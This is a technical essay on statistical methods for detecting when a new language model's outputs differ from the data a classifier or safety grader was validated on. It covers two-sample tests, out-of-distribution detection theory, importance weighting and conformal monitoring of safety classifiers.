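The classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier, here called the separator, to tell old outputs from new ones. The separator learns from part of each set and is tested on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, it can do no better than guess.

Suppose a separator, trained to tell old outputs from new ones, is right on 60% of 200 held-out texts, half of them old and half new. Guessing would be right on 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.54 percentage points. The separator is therefore 10 / 3.54 = 2.8 standard errors above chance. Guessing would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, only about once in 200 tries. This is good evidence that the two populations differ, even though a separator that is wrong on 40% of texts would make a poor detector.

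### Which test needs the fewest samples

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made the founding comparison of such tests for modern classifiers. They took two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and altered the new images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, or removing examples of one class. They then counted how often each test detected the change at a 5% significance level:

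| Share of shifts detected | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on the classifier's predicted labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Separator | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |

The tests on the classifier's own probabilities did best overall, and anyone whose classifier gives probabilities can run them. Earlier theory had justified such tests only for label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues were surprised at how well the tests worked on other shifts. Many language-model judges give only a label, so the chi-squared row is the relevant one for them. The chi-squared test compares how often each label occurs in the two sets, and it needed several times as many images to do as well as the tests on probabilities.

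The separator did badly on small samples, partly because training it uses half of the images. But people can also look at the items it most confidently assigns to the new set to see what has changed.

With 100 images, the best test detected the change 64% of the time when the researchers altered every image, but 25% of the time when they altered only a tenth of them. They suggest outlier detection when so few images are altered.

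The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues used a check that needs some labels and found that the difference does not harm the classifier. All of these experiments used images, and they left language to future work.

### How easily the tests tell language models apart

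Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and their customers cannot see what is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, testing whether a company's outputs come from the same distribution as the published model's. They asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with at most 50 tokens per completion. Their kernel gives two completions of different prompts a similarity of zero. For two completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions where their tokens match, which makes it a version of the Hamming distance.

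Gao and colleagues compared five models with copies that were either quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory) or watermarked (nudged towards certain words so that the provider can recognise the text later). The differences were small. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance that the test detects a real difference.

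Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Gao and colleagues tested every pair among 13 models, comparing characters instead of tokens because the models tokenize text differently. The test had 100% power for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where it was 75%. More than half the time, the test could also distinguish Llama 3 8B from a version trained for just 42 more steps on computer code, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia passages. A provider's minor update may therefore be enough to make a test reject.

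Sun, Yin and colleagues used a separator to study how models differ (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a text classifier on 10,000 responses from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of held-out responses, where guessing would give 20%. Four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 were harder to tell apart, with pairwise accuracies between 63.1% and 85.5%. When all the responses came from one model under different sampling methods, accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

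Much of the signal is in word choice. With punctuation removed and the words in random order, the separator still identified which of the five chat models wrote a response 88.9% of the time. With everything removed except formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%. After another language model had paraphrased every response, a separator trained on the paraphrases was still 91.4% accurate, and accuracy after translation into Chinese was 91.8%. Only summarising lowered accuracy substantially, but it was still 58.1%, so the models also differ in what they include.

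These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less alike. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. If developers increasingly train on the same synthetic text, their models could become harder to distinguish. However, 59.8% is almost the accuracy in the worked example above, where 200 held-out texts were enough to detect a difference.

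Tests do miss some differences. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained separators to distinguish four models from their quantised copies and got accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would give. They also ran Gao and colleagues' MMD test and found that its power stayed below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models. That is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4%, although their figure also covers watermarking and heavier compression. The disagreement matters little for someone checking a classifier, because a quantised copy that nobody can distinguish from the original is unlikely to undermine the classifier's validation.

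### A test that nearly always rejects

With a truly new model, then, the tester knows the result in advance. Nobody believes that two different models produce exactly the same distribution of text, and the test will confirm that they don't once there are enough samples. For a separator, the number of held-out texts needed to reach the 2.8 standard errors of the earlier example is 2/(a − 0.5)², where a is its accuracy:

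| Separator's accuracy | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|
| 63% (the closest pair of Qwen models) | about 120 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 52% | 5,000 |
| 51% | 20,000 |

A separator that is right 52% of the time has found almost nothing, but 5,000 texts make its result as significant as 60% on 200. With only 50 texts, 60% is 1.4 standard errors above chance, and the test passes. A low p-value can therefore mean a large difference or a large sample, and a high one can mean that the tester didn't collect much text. (Training the separator also takes text. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 responses per model, far more than most people label.)

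This makes the size of the difference more informative than the p-value. The separator's accuracy and MMD both measure that size. Neither depends on sample size the way a p-value does, although both are noisy when samples are small.

The size of the difference between the old and new outputs is still only a rough guide to how much the classifier's error rate will change, because what changed also matters. In the storytelling example, 10% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones are narratives. A separator that looks only at genre, and guesses "new" for every story, is right on 60% of the new answers and 90% of the old ones, or 75% overall. The classifier's error rate rises from 7.5% to 20%. If another new model kept the old mix of genres but began every answer with "Certainly!", which the old model never did, the separator could be right on 100% of answers. The classifier's error rate would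 stay at 7.5% if it ignored that word.

Gao and colleagues' results show that the connection can be loose even for the simpler question of whether a difference in outputs predicts a difference in the models' own accuracy. They compared different companies' versions of the same models on a set of programming problems. The MMD between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Some pairs had a high MMD but almost equal scores because both versions failed nearly every problem, in different ways. Labels are still needed to determine how well a difference in outputs predicts the errors of a classifier that grades them.

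### Narrowing the comparison

One reply from defenders of population tests is to use a coarser kernel, so that the test responds only to differences that could matter. The Hamming kernel is a bad choice for checking a grader because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word by a place, so two otherwise identical answers match at almost no positions. For tasks with an automatic check, Gao and colleagues mention a much coarser kernel that depends only on whether each output passes. The test can then reject only if the two models differ in accuracy.

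Somebody checking a classifier of tone could first strip out greetings and formatting, or compare summaries of the answers. But coarsening the outputs, like writing artificial outliers for a detector, requires someone to decide beforehand which differences matter. If the kernel ignores formatting but bullet points sway the classifier, the test will pass when it should have failed. Coarsening also may not remove the original problem, since a separator could still pick the right source from five for most of Sun and colleagues' summaries.

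Another reply is to test what the classifier computes, either its scores or its internal activations. A classifier that ignores greetings should give the same scores with and without them, so a KS test on its scores would pass in the "Certainly!" example. Rabanser and colleagues' results also favour this approach. But label shift alone can make the test reject. In the earlier table on label shift, the classifier has the same false negative and false positive rates on both models' answers, but it flags 27.5% of the old model's answers and 6.5% of the new model's. With 200 answers from each model, these shares differ by almost six standard errors, so the test rejects.

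I think the most promising reply is to compare the new difference, if possible, with a baseline of differences that turned out not to matter.

Suppose a team has validated the classifier on five past models and its error rates held up on all of them. The team can measure how far each model's outputs are from the reference outputs, and worry only if the new model's outputs are farther than those of all five.

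With only five past models, a sixth that is no different in kind still has a one in six chance of being the farthest, a false alarm rate of 17%. Lowering that rate to 5% would require 19 past models, and Zhang and Coston had 11 models in total. The calculation also holds only if models arrive in random order, but models change steadily over time, so the newest may well be the farthest from the reference outputs every time.

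The distance between two models' outputs also depends on the measure. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, compared about three million texts, nearly all of them from 12 language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not at all alike in the words they used, but they were similar by a measure based on BERT, a neural network that represents words in context. A classifier trained to identify the source of a text also tended to confuse the two. A baseline built on word counts would therefore show a large change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but one built on embeddings might not.

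Sun and colleagues left one model out, trained a separator to tell the others apart, and ran it on the missing model's responses. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Someone with separate error rates for each past model could use this method to find the one closest to the new model and start from its error rate as a more specific baseline. However, the separator always assigns a response to one of the models it was trained on, even when none of them is close.

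### Monitoring a stream of scores

The discussion so far assumes two fixed sets of text. In a live product, text arrives continuously and a provider may change the model without telling anyone, so some people want a test that runs all the time. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work well, because twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes.

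Leong (2026) handles this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* by calibrating the alarm on whole streams. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier and computes the KS distance between them and a fixed set of earlier scores. Leong ran 50 streams without shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

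The main experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of runs. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

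Leong warns that these figures measure the detection of changed scores, not lost accuracy. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that graded every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. The experiment also used prompts rather than model outputs, so it doesn't test what happens when a new model starts answering.

An MMD test on the classifiers' internal activations was even more sensitive. It detected the shift in all 120 streams that Leong tried, as soon as it had a full window of shifted prompts, but it did not distinguish between kinds of shift. The problem of nearly certain rejection therefore also arises in a live monitor.

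Ordinary variety in benign traffic also caused false alarms. Leong built a more realistic stream of benign traffic from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran the score monitor on one of the classifiers. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. The classifier had scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those before the test, but the scores of the rest still differed enough to cause false alarms.

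Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, a baseline of the kind described above, reduced false alarms to 2.6%. But this has the same drawback as adding Swahili to a detector's reference data, because the monitor now accepts creative writing whether or not the classifier grades it correctly.

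## The objection that detectors do not measure what they are said to measure

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, though the answer is nearly always no. A detector is supposed to check the same thing for a single output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors check something else. Distance scores measure how unusual the network's representation of an input is, and confidence scores measure how uncertain the network is about the label. Both scores can miss an input from a new source or flag a familiar one. They argue that better formulas won't help, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what sets unfamiliar inputs apart.

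In the simplest example, an image network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A feature like fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have fur too. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The same could happen to a text classifier trained to tell insults from polite replies. If it relies on rude words, it will represent polite but dangerous advice much like any other polite reply.

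Confidence scores can be low for familiar images and high for foreign ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes at once. A network trained on ImageNet gives them low confidence scores, although they are as familiar as any others. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could separate only these photographs from photographs of new classes, the AUROCs were about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs, so the scores separated the two no better than guessing. Across 14 networks and three sets of foreign images, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of the foreign images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

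### Missing information and irrelevant information

A distance score can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the formula uses it badly. To tell which, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear separator to each network's features for familiar and foreign images. They call it an oracle because it learns from the foreign images, which an ordinary detector never sees in advance. They argue that no method using those features can eliminate the errors the oracle still makes.

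On the harder sets of foreign images, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups, and its error fell only slowly as networks grew. Even the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, left an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes. Calling this error "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle was linear. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, and a nearest-neighbour detector can follow curved boundaries.

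The oracle still did much better than the real detectors. Li and colleagues attribute much of that gap to directions in the feature space that are unrelated to the novelty. Such directions matter because their ordinary variation can hide a foreign input. Suppose the features vary independently in 10 directions, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A foreign input that is off by three standard deviations in one direction adds 9 to this distance, which is about two of the distance's standard deviations and fairly easy to notice. With 1,000 directions, the average distance is 1,000 and its standard deviation is about 45, so the same 9 is only a fifth of a standard deviation.

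Li and colleagues tested this by computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the useful directions. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the familiar and foreign features together, and kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For vision transformers, one of the two kinds of network they tested, the increase closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

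But the right directions depended on the kind of novelty. The 32 directions that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and at detecting the plants and animals in a collection called iNaturalist. Someone who has only the reference data can't know which directions to keep. Two published methods that try to infer this from the reference data gave the transformers little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

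### Common remedies

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies, including adding a distance score to a confidence score, much as Feng and colleagues added detectors to guard models in MOOD. The sum helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. If a network assigns a dog and a cat the same features, it also assigns them the same confidence, so the combined score cannot distinguish them.

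Ensembles have a different problem. Their members disagree when several solutions fit the training data, and more data rules out more of those solutions. With unlimited familiar data, the members would agree everywhere, including on foreign inputs. Li and colleagues used a related method that represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, and it became worse at detecting foreign inputs as the amount of familiar data grew. This may partly explain why the ensemble in MOOD did not help.

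Another remedy is to train the classifier on examples of an extra class, "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) reports that a separator trained on an image classifier's output probabilities, with pictures of food as the foreign examples, generalised well to other foreign images. But many of the pairs it tested, such as cars and house numbers, look very different, while hamsters resemble porcupines, a familiar class. Abbas and colleagues' results on text fit this pattern, since their artificial outliers helped much more with mathematics and code than with new kinds of harm.

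### Modelling the data instead

If a classifier's features are the problem, it seems natural to drop the classifier and model the reference data directly. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of an input among the reference data (or its density, for continuous data such as images). Perplexity is a score of this kind. Li and colleagues object that p(x) is only half of what a detector needs. Writing q(x) for the probability of x in the new data, Bayes' rule gives

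P(new | x) / P(old | x) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [P(new) / P(old)]

An input that is rare in the old data may be even rarer in the new data, in which case its rarity is not evidence that it came from the new data.

They illustrate this with single numbers in place of texts. Old values are normally distributed with mean 0 and new values with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the old data ranks −3 as very unfamiliar, although −3 is much more likely to be old than new. Ranking values by p(x), their density under that model, gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while treating larger values as newer gives 0.92. A worse model of the old data, with its mean far below 0, would produce the better ranking.

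The probability of a single output also depends on how many different outputs of its kind the model can produce. If a chatbot refuses in a few stock phrases but never writes the same essay twice, any particular refusal is far more probable than any particular essay, even if the chatbot writes essays much more often than it refuses. A detector based on probability would then rank ordinary essays as less familiar than refusals.

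Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a striking failure of this approach. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs mentioned earlier, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. They did the same with pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means that the model assigns the image a higher density:

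| Training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model assigned a higher probability density to the foreign images than to familiar ones. Each photograph consists of 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. It did not hold in reverse, since a model trained on images of house numbers did not favour the photographs.

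One explanation is that these models favour simple data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure occurs particularly when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that normalizing flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which carries over to almost any image. Perplexity could fail similarly on a new model that writes blandly and repetitively. If function calls are easy to predict, this would also explain why adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden function use in MOOD.

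### Typical outputs and probability ratios

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a repair. The most probable item in a distribution can be one that almost never occurs. Take 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100, so a typical result has about 75. The repair is to flag inputs whose probability is unusually high as well as those whose probability is unusually low:

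T(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. Applied to text, the method would flag an answer that is unusually easy to predict. It detected the foreign images in several of the cases where probability alone had failed.

Researchers disagree about whether the earlier failures mean that the generative models are bad. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, share the view that typical inputs and high-density inputs may differ, so the models need not be at fault. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models. They argue that images of house numbers would never appear in a collection of animal and vehicle images, however large, so a correct model would give them a probability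 of zero.

They also show that a small error in the model can make detection fail. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar items and 10,000 foreign ones that should never occur. A model that wrongly gives the foreign items 1% of the total probability assigns each of them 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ it assigns each familiar item. It therefore ranks every foreign item as more familiar than every familiar one, for an AUROC of 0. Yet it would generate a foreign item only 1% of the time, and its average log-probability on familiar data would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. So a language model's good writing is weak evidence that its perplexity will detect unfamiliar text.

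On this account, the typicality test works because it compensates for a known error, so it may fail where the error is different. Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. For example, in a high-dimensional normal distribution, the point at the centre is highly atypical in its distance from the centre, which is zero, but typical in the average of its coordinates.

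Another repair is to divide by the probability under a second model, as in the ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained language model described earlier. Diers and Pigorsch describe a version by Ren and colleagues, who split an input into meaning S and background B and assume that p(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_B). They train the second model on randomly perturbed data so that it mainly learns the background, which then largely cancels in the ratio. However, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail on some foreign data. Zhang and colleagues give a general reason. The ratio is the best possible test if the second model describes the actual foreign data, but a test whose second model suits one kind of foreign data loses power against another.

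### When detection is provably impossible

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector works against every kind of novelty. A detector gives each output a score, and different outputs can share a score. If this happens over more than a negligible part of the score range, some new distribution produces the same scores in the same proportions but with different outputs. The detector does no better than chance on that distribution, even if its builder knew the reference distribution exactly. For example, if the score were the length of an answer, a model that wrote nonsense of the usual lengths would pass.

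The theorem concerns decisions about one output at a time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a round cloud of points, moving each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A detector based on the cloud's density can't distinguish the moved points from the originals. But anyone who saw 50 of the moved points together would notice that they lie on a line, so a population test could detect the change.

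A second theorem shows that no detector can be perfect if some outputs of the new model could also have come from the old distribution. Language models nearly always overlap in this way, since two of them can easily give the same short answer. This is less worrying for someone checking a classifier, because a classifier that takes only the text as input will treat the same answer in the same way whichever model wrote it, and the correct label will also be the same unless there is concept shift.

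Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a method could learn to detect novelty from familiar data alone. They consider a collection of possible situations, each consisting of a familiar distribution and a foreign one. Detection is learnable if one training method gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation, given enough familiar data. Their main results are:

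- **All situations allowed:** Detection is not learnable, provided the method has at least two different detectors to choose from. The difficulty comes from overlap. Where familiar and foreign inputs coincide, the best verdict depends on how common the foreign ones are, and familiar data contain no information about that.
- **No overlap:** Detection is still not learnable if the detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, as neural networks generally do), at least one accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar, and each possible input is rejected by at least one.
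- **No overlap, with fully connected neural networks:** Detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
- **A finite number of familiar distributions and a bounded input space:** Detection is learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best result on the familiar data and on every allowed kind of foreign data at once.

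The third result offers little reassurance about texts of limited length, even though they are finite in number. It guarantees success only as the reference data grow without limit, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting the amount of data needed depend on the situation. Detection then becomes learnable if familiar and foreign inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart, though not if they merely don't overlap. Given that separation, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can accept everything within τ of a reference input and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and with enough reference data it accepts almost every familiar one.

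Such a gap is plausible between photographs and house numbers, but less so between an honest report that a function call failed and a lie that it succeeded, because the two may differ by one word. The theorems show that a detector's users need some assumption about how a new model's outputs will differ, and that success on one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success on another. They don't show that a detector will fail on any particular new model.

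### How much of the objection applies to text

Nearly all of Li and colleagues' experiments use images. The one text experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, four confidence scores also accepted 95–96% of the pairs in SNLI, a collection based on image captions. A detector that accepted 95% of pairs at random would have done as well. For QNLI, a collection adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the acceptance rates are 83–88% in the detailed results but more than 92% in the main text.

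SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, however, so BART may have labelled many of those pairs correctly. Flagging them would then have been a false alarm for someone checking BART's accuracy. The dog example is different, because a network whose only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck has no correct label for a dog. A safety classifier is more like BART, because any answer, however strange, is either safe or unsafe under the rubric, and the classifier may label it correctly.

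This also makes confidence scores look somewhat better. Li and colleagues count it as an error when a score flags a familiar but ambiguous input. A reviewer looking for wrong labels might want to see that input, since the classifier is more likely to have misjudged it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image networks and 21 detectors, confirms that confidence scores confuse such inputs with foreign ones. The scores became much worse at recognising foreign images when the familiar images in the comparison were ones the network had misclassified. Other detectors could still tell misclassified familiar images from foreign ones, which counts against the broadest version of Li and colleagues' claim. The striped textures remain a problem on either view, because the network is confident about them and any label it gives them is wrong.

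A stronger reply is that text detectors need not use a narrow classifier's features. A general text embedding comes from a model trained on far more than insults and politeness, so it may well represent the difference between a cat and a dog, or between good and bad advice. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining usually helps, especially when the pretraining data include examples like the unfamiliar ones. But richer features also contain more irrelevant directions. In MOOD, the Mahalanobis distance worked better on the guard model's features than on the pretrained model's, even though some unfamiliar failures were close to familiar conversations in the guard model's features. Guard training may have removed some useful information while shrinking many directions unrelated to harm.

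Some of the reported failures may also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a direct response to Li and colleagues, describes a benchmark whose supposedly foreign data included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Yet the paper presents its findings as complementary to the objection. On a different set of tests, it found a gap between detectors that see only familiar data and an oracle that sees both kinds.

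### Training a separator on the new outputs

Li and colleagues assume that nobody has seen the foreign data in advance. But someone checking a classifier on a new model usually has thousands of unlabelled outputs from that model. They can train a separator to distinguish old outputs from new ones, as in the classifier two-sample test, and use its score for each output. This separator is the oracle from Li and colleagues' experiments, and it can be used in practice here.

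A separator also estimates the quantity that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate. If it trains on equal numbers of old and new outputs, the ideal score is

s(x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

so that s(x) / [1 − s(x)] = q(x) / p(x). In the storytelling example, stories make up 10% of the old outputs and 60% of the new ones. If genre is the only difference, a story gets a score of 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and an expository answer 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.31. Nobody has to choose the relevant directions beforehand, because the separator learns them from the new outputs.

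The separator needs enough examples of a difference to learn it. It could easily learn to recognize stories, but it could learn almost nothing from three answers in a private shorthand among ten thousand. Detectors trained only on reference data are meant to catch such rare failures, but the objection fully applies to them because nobody knows in advance which features would reveal those failures.

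Even with plenty of examples, the separator can only show that an output is characteristic of the new model, not that the classifier misclassifies it, as in the "Certainly!" example. Converting that score to an error rate requires further assumptions, as does any estimate of a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled outputs.

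## The case for estimating the classifier's accuracy without new labels

People who run a classifier on a new model's outputs mostly want to know how often it is wrong. Detectors and two-sample tests don't measure this, because both can flag differences that leave the classifier's grades unchanged. Some researchers therefore estimate the new error rate directly instead of testing for resemblance, so that only harmful shifts count. They use the labelled reference outputs, the unlabelled new ones and the classifier's own scores. Every such method assumes that something stayed the same when the model changed.

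### Reweighting the reference outputs

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, so that e(x), the classifier's chance of error on a text, stays the same. In that case

error on the new model = Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The last sum is a weighted average over the reference outputs, which already have labels. The earlier estimate of 20% for the storytelling model was a simple case, in which each story in the reference data gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 and each expository answer gets 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44. When the relevant differences are unknown, the weights can be calculated from the separator described earlier, as s(x) / [1 − s(x)].

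Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. This loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². With 200 reference outputs, 20 of them stories, the effective sample size is about 53, so the 200 labels give an estimate roughly as precise as 53 labels on the new outputs would. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of text that is missing from the reference outputs.

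Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried importance weighting on language-model judges. Each judge stated a probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarising. They prove that exact weights would give the right result under covariate shift. Their implementation worked as it should in artificial tests where they knew how the data had changed. It failed between real tasks, and they trace the failure to representing the texts by counts of words and word pairs in the questions.

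They also warn against reading too much into such a failure. The correct labels may have changed, the old data may lack texts similar to some of the new ones, the estimated weights may be wrong, or there may be too few examples. Their samples were small, with 24 labelled items for fitting each correction and 16 unlabelled items from the new task.

### When the weights collapse

Leong found a more basic problem while using importance weights for conformal prediction. A conformal method outputs a set of labels designed to contain the correct label a fixed share of the time, called the coverage, which here is 90%. For each labelled reference example, the method computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It uses roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as a cutoff. For a new text, the set includes every label whose score falls below the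 cutoff, and the system abstains if the set is empty or contains both labels.

Coverage can fall when the texts change. Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore it by computing the percentile with importance weights. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression on the classifiers' embeddings, limited them to between 0.1 and 10, and used 300 reference examples. For paraphrased harmful prompts, the results were:

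| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

The regression separated old from new embeddings perfectly, so it gave every reference example almost no chance of being new, and every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the method made almost no adjustment. The effective sample size was therefore 300 out of 300, which looks ideal, and the output included no warning that the method had failed.

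Some of that separation was spurious, because the embeddings had too many dimensions for the number of texts. Text-Moderation represents a text by 768 numbers, and with only 500 texts a linear boundary can usually separate any two groups, even random ones. Leong confirmed this by randomly splitting embeddings from a single source into "old" and "new". The regression was right on 94% of the texts it had trained on but did little better than guessing on others (AUROC 0.53), and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

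Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions of greatest variance raised coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong did not measure whether the reduction restores coverage on the other kinds of shift.

Leong again compared harmless prompts with ones labelled harmful, which is not a clean test of covariate shift, so the coverage figures warrant some caution. A safety classifier's embeddings should also separate these two kinds of text well, which may have made a collapse more likely than it would be between two models' ordinary answers.

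Still, separators can tell chat models apart almost perfectly, and then even exact weights are of little use. Suppose a separator is right on 97% of texts and gives a score of 0.97 to those it identifies as new and 0.03 to the rest. Of 200 reference outputs, 194 get a weight of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.03, and the 6 it misidentifies as new get 0.97 / 0.03 = 32. The effective sample size is about 6, so the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on whether the classifier was right about those six outputs. With perfect separation, as in the "Certainly!" example, the correct weights are all zero and there is no estimate, although the classifier's error rate hasn't changed.

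One solution is to compute the weights from a few features, such as genre, and ignore the rest. This works if the classifier's error rate within each genre is the same for both models. It requires knowing which features matter, as choosing a coarser kernel does in a two-sample test. Keeping the 32 directions of greatest variance avoids that decision, but those directions may not be the ones that affect the classifier's errors.

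Prinster and colleagues build importance weights into a live monitor in *WATCH* (2025). The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each new score, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance of reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the stream runs, so reaching 20 is a reason for an alarm. The weights let the monitor adapt to covariate shift as it runs, but they are also density ratios, so text from a very different model would probably cause similar trouble.

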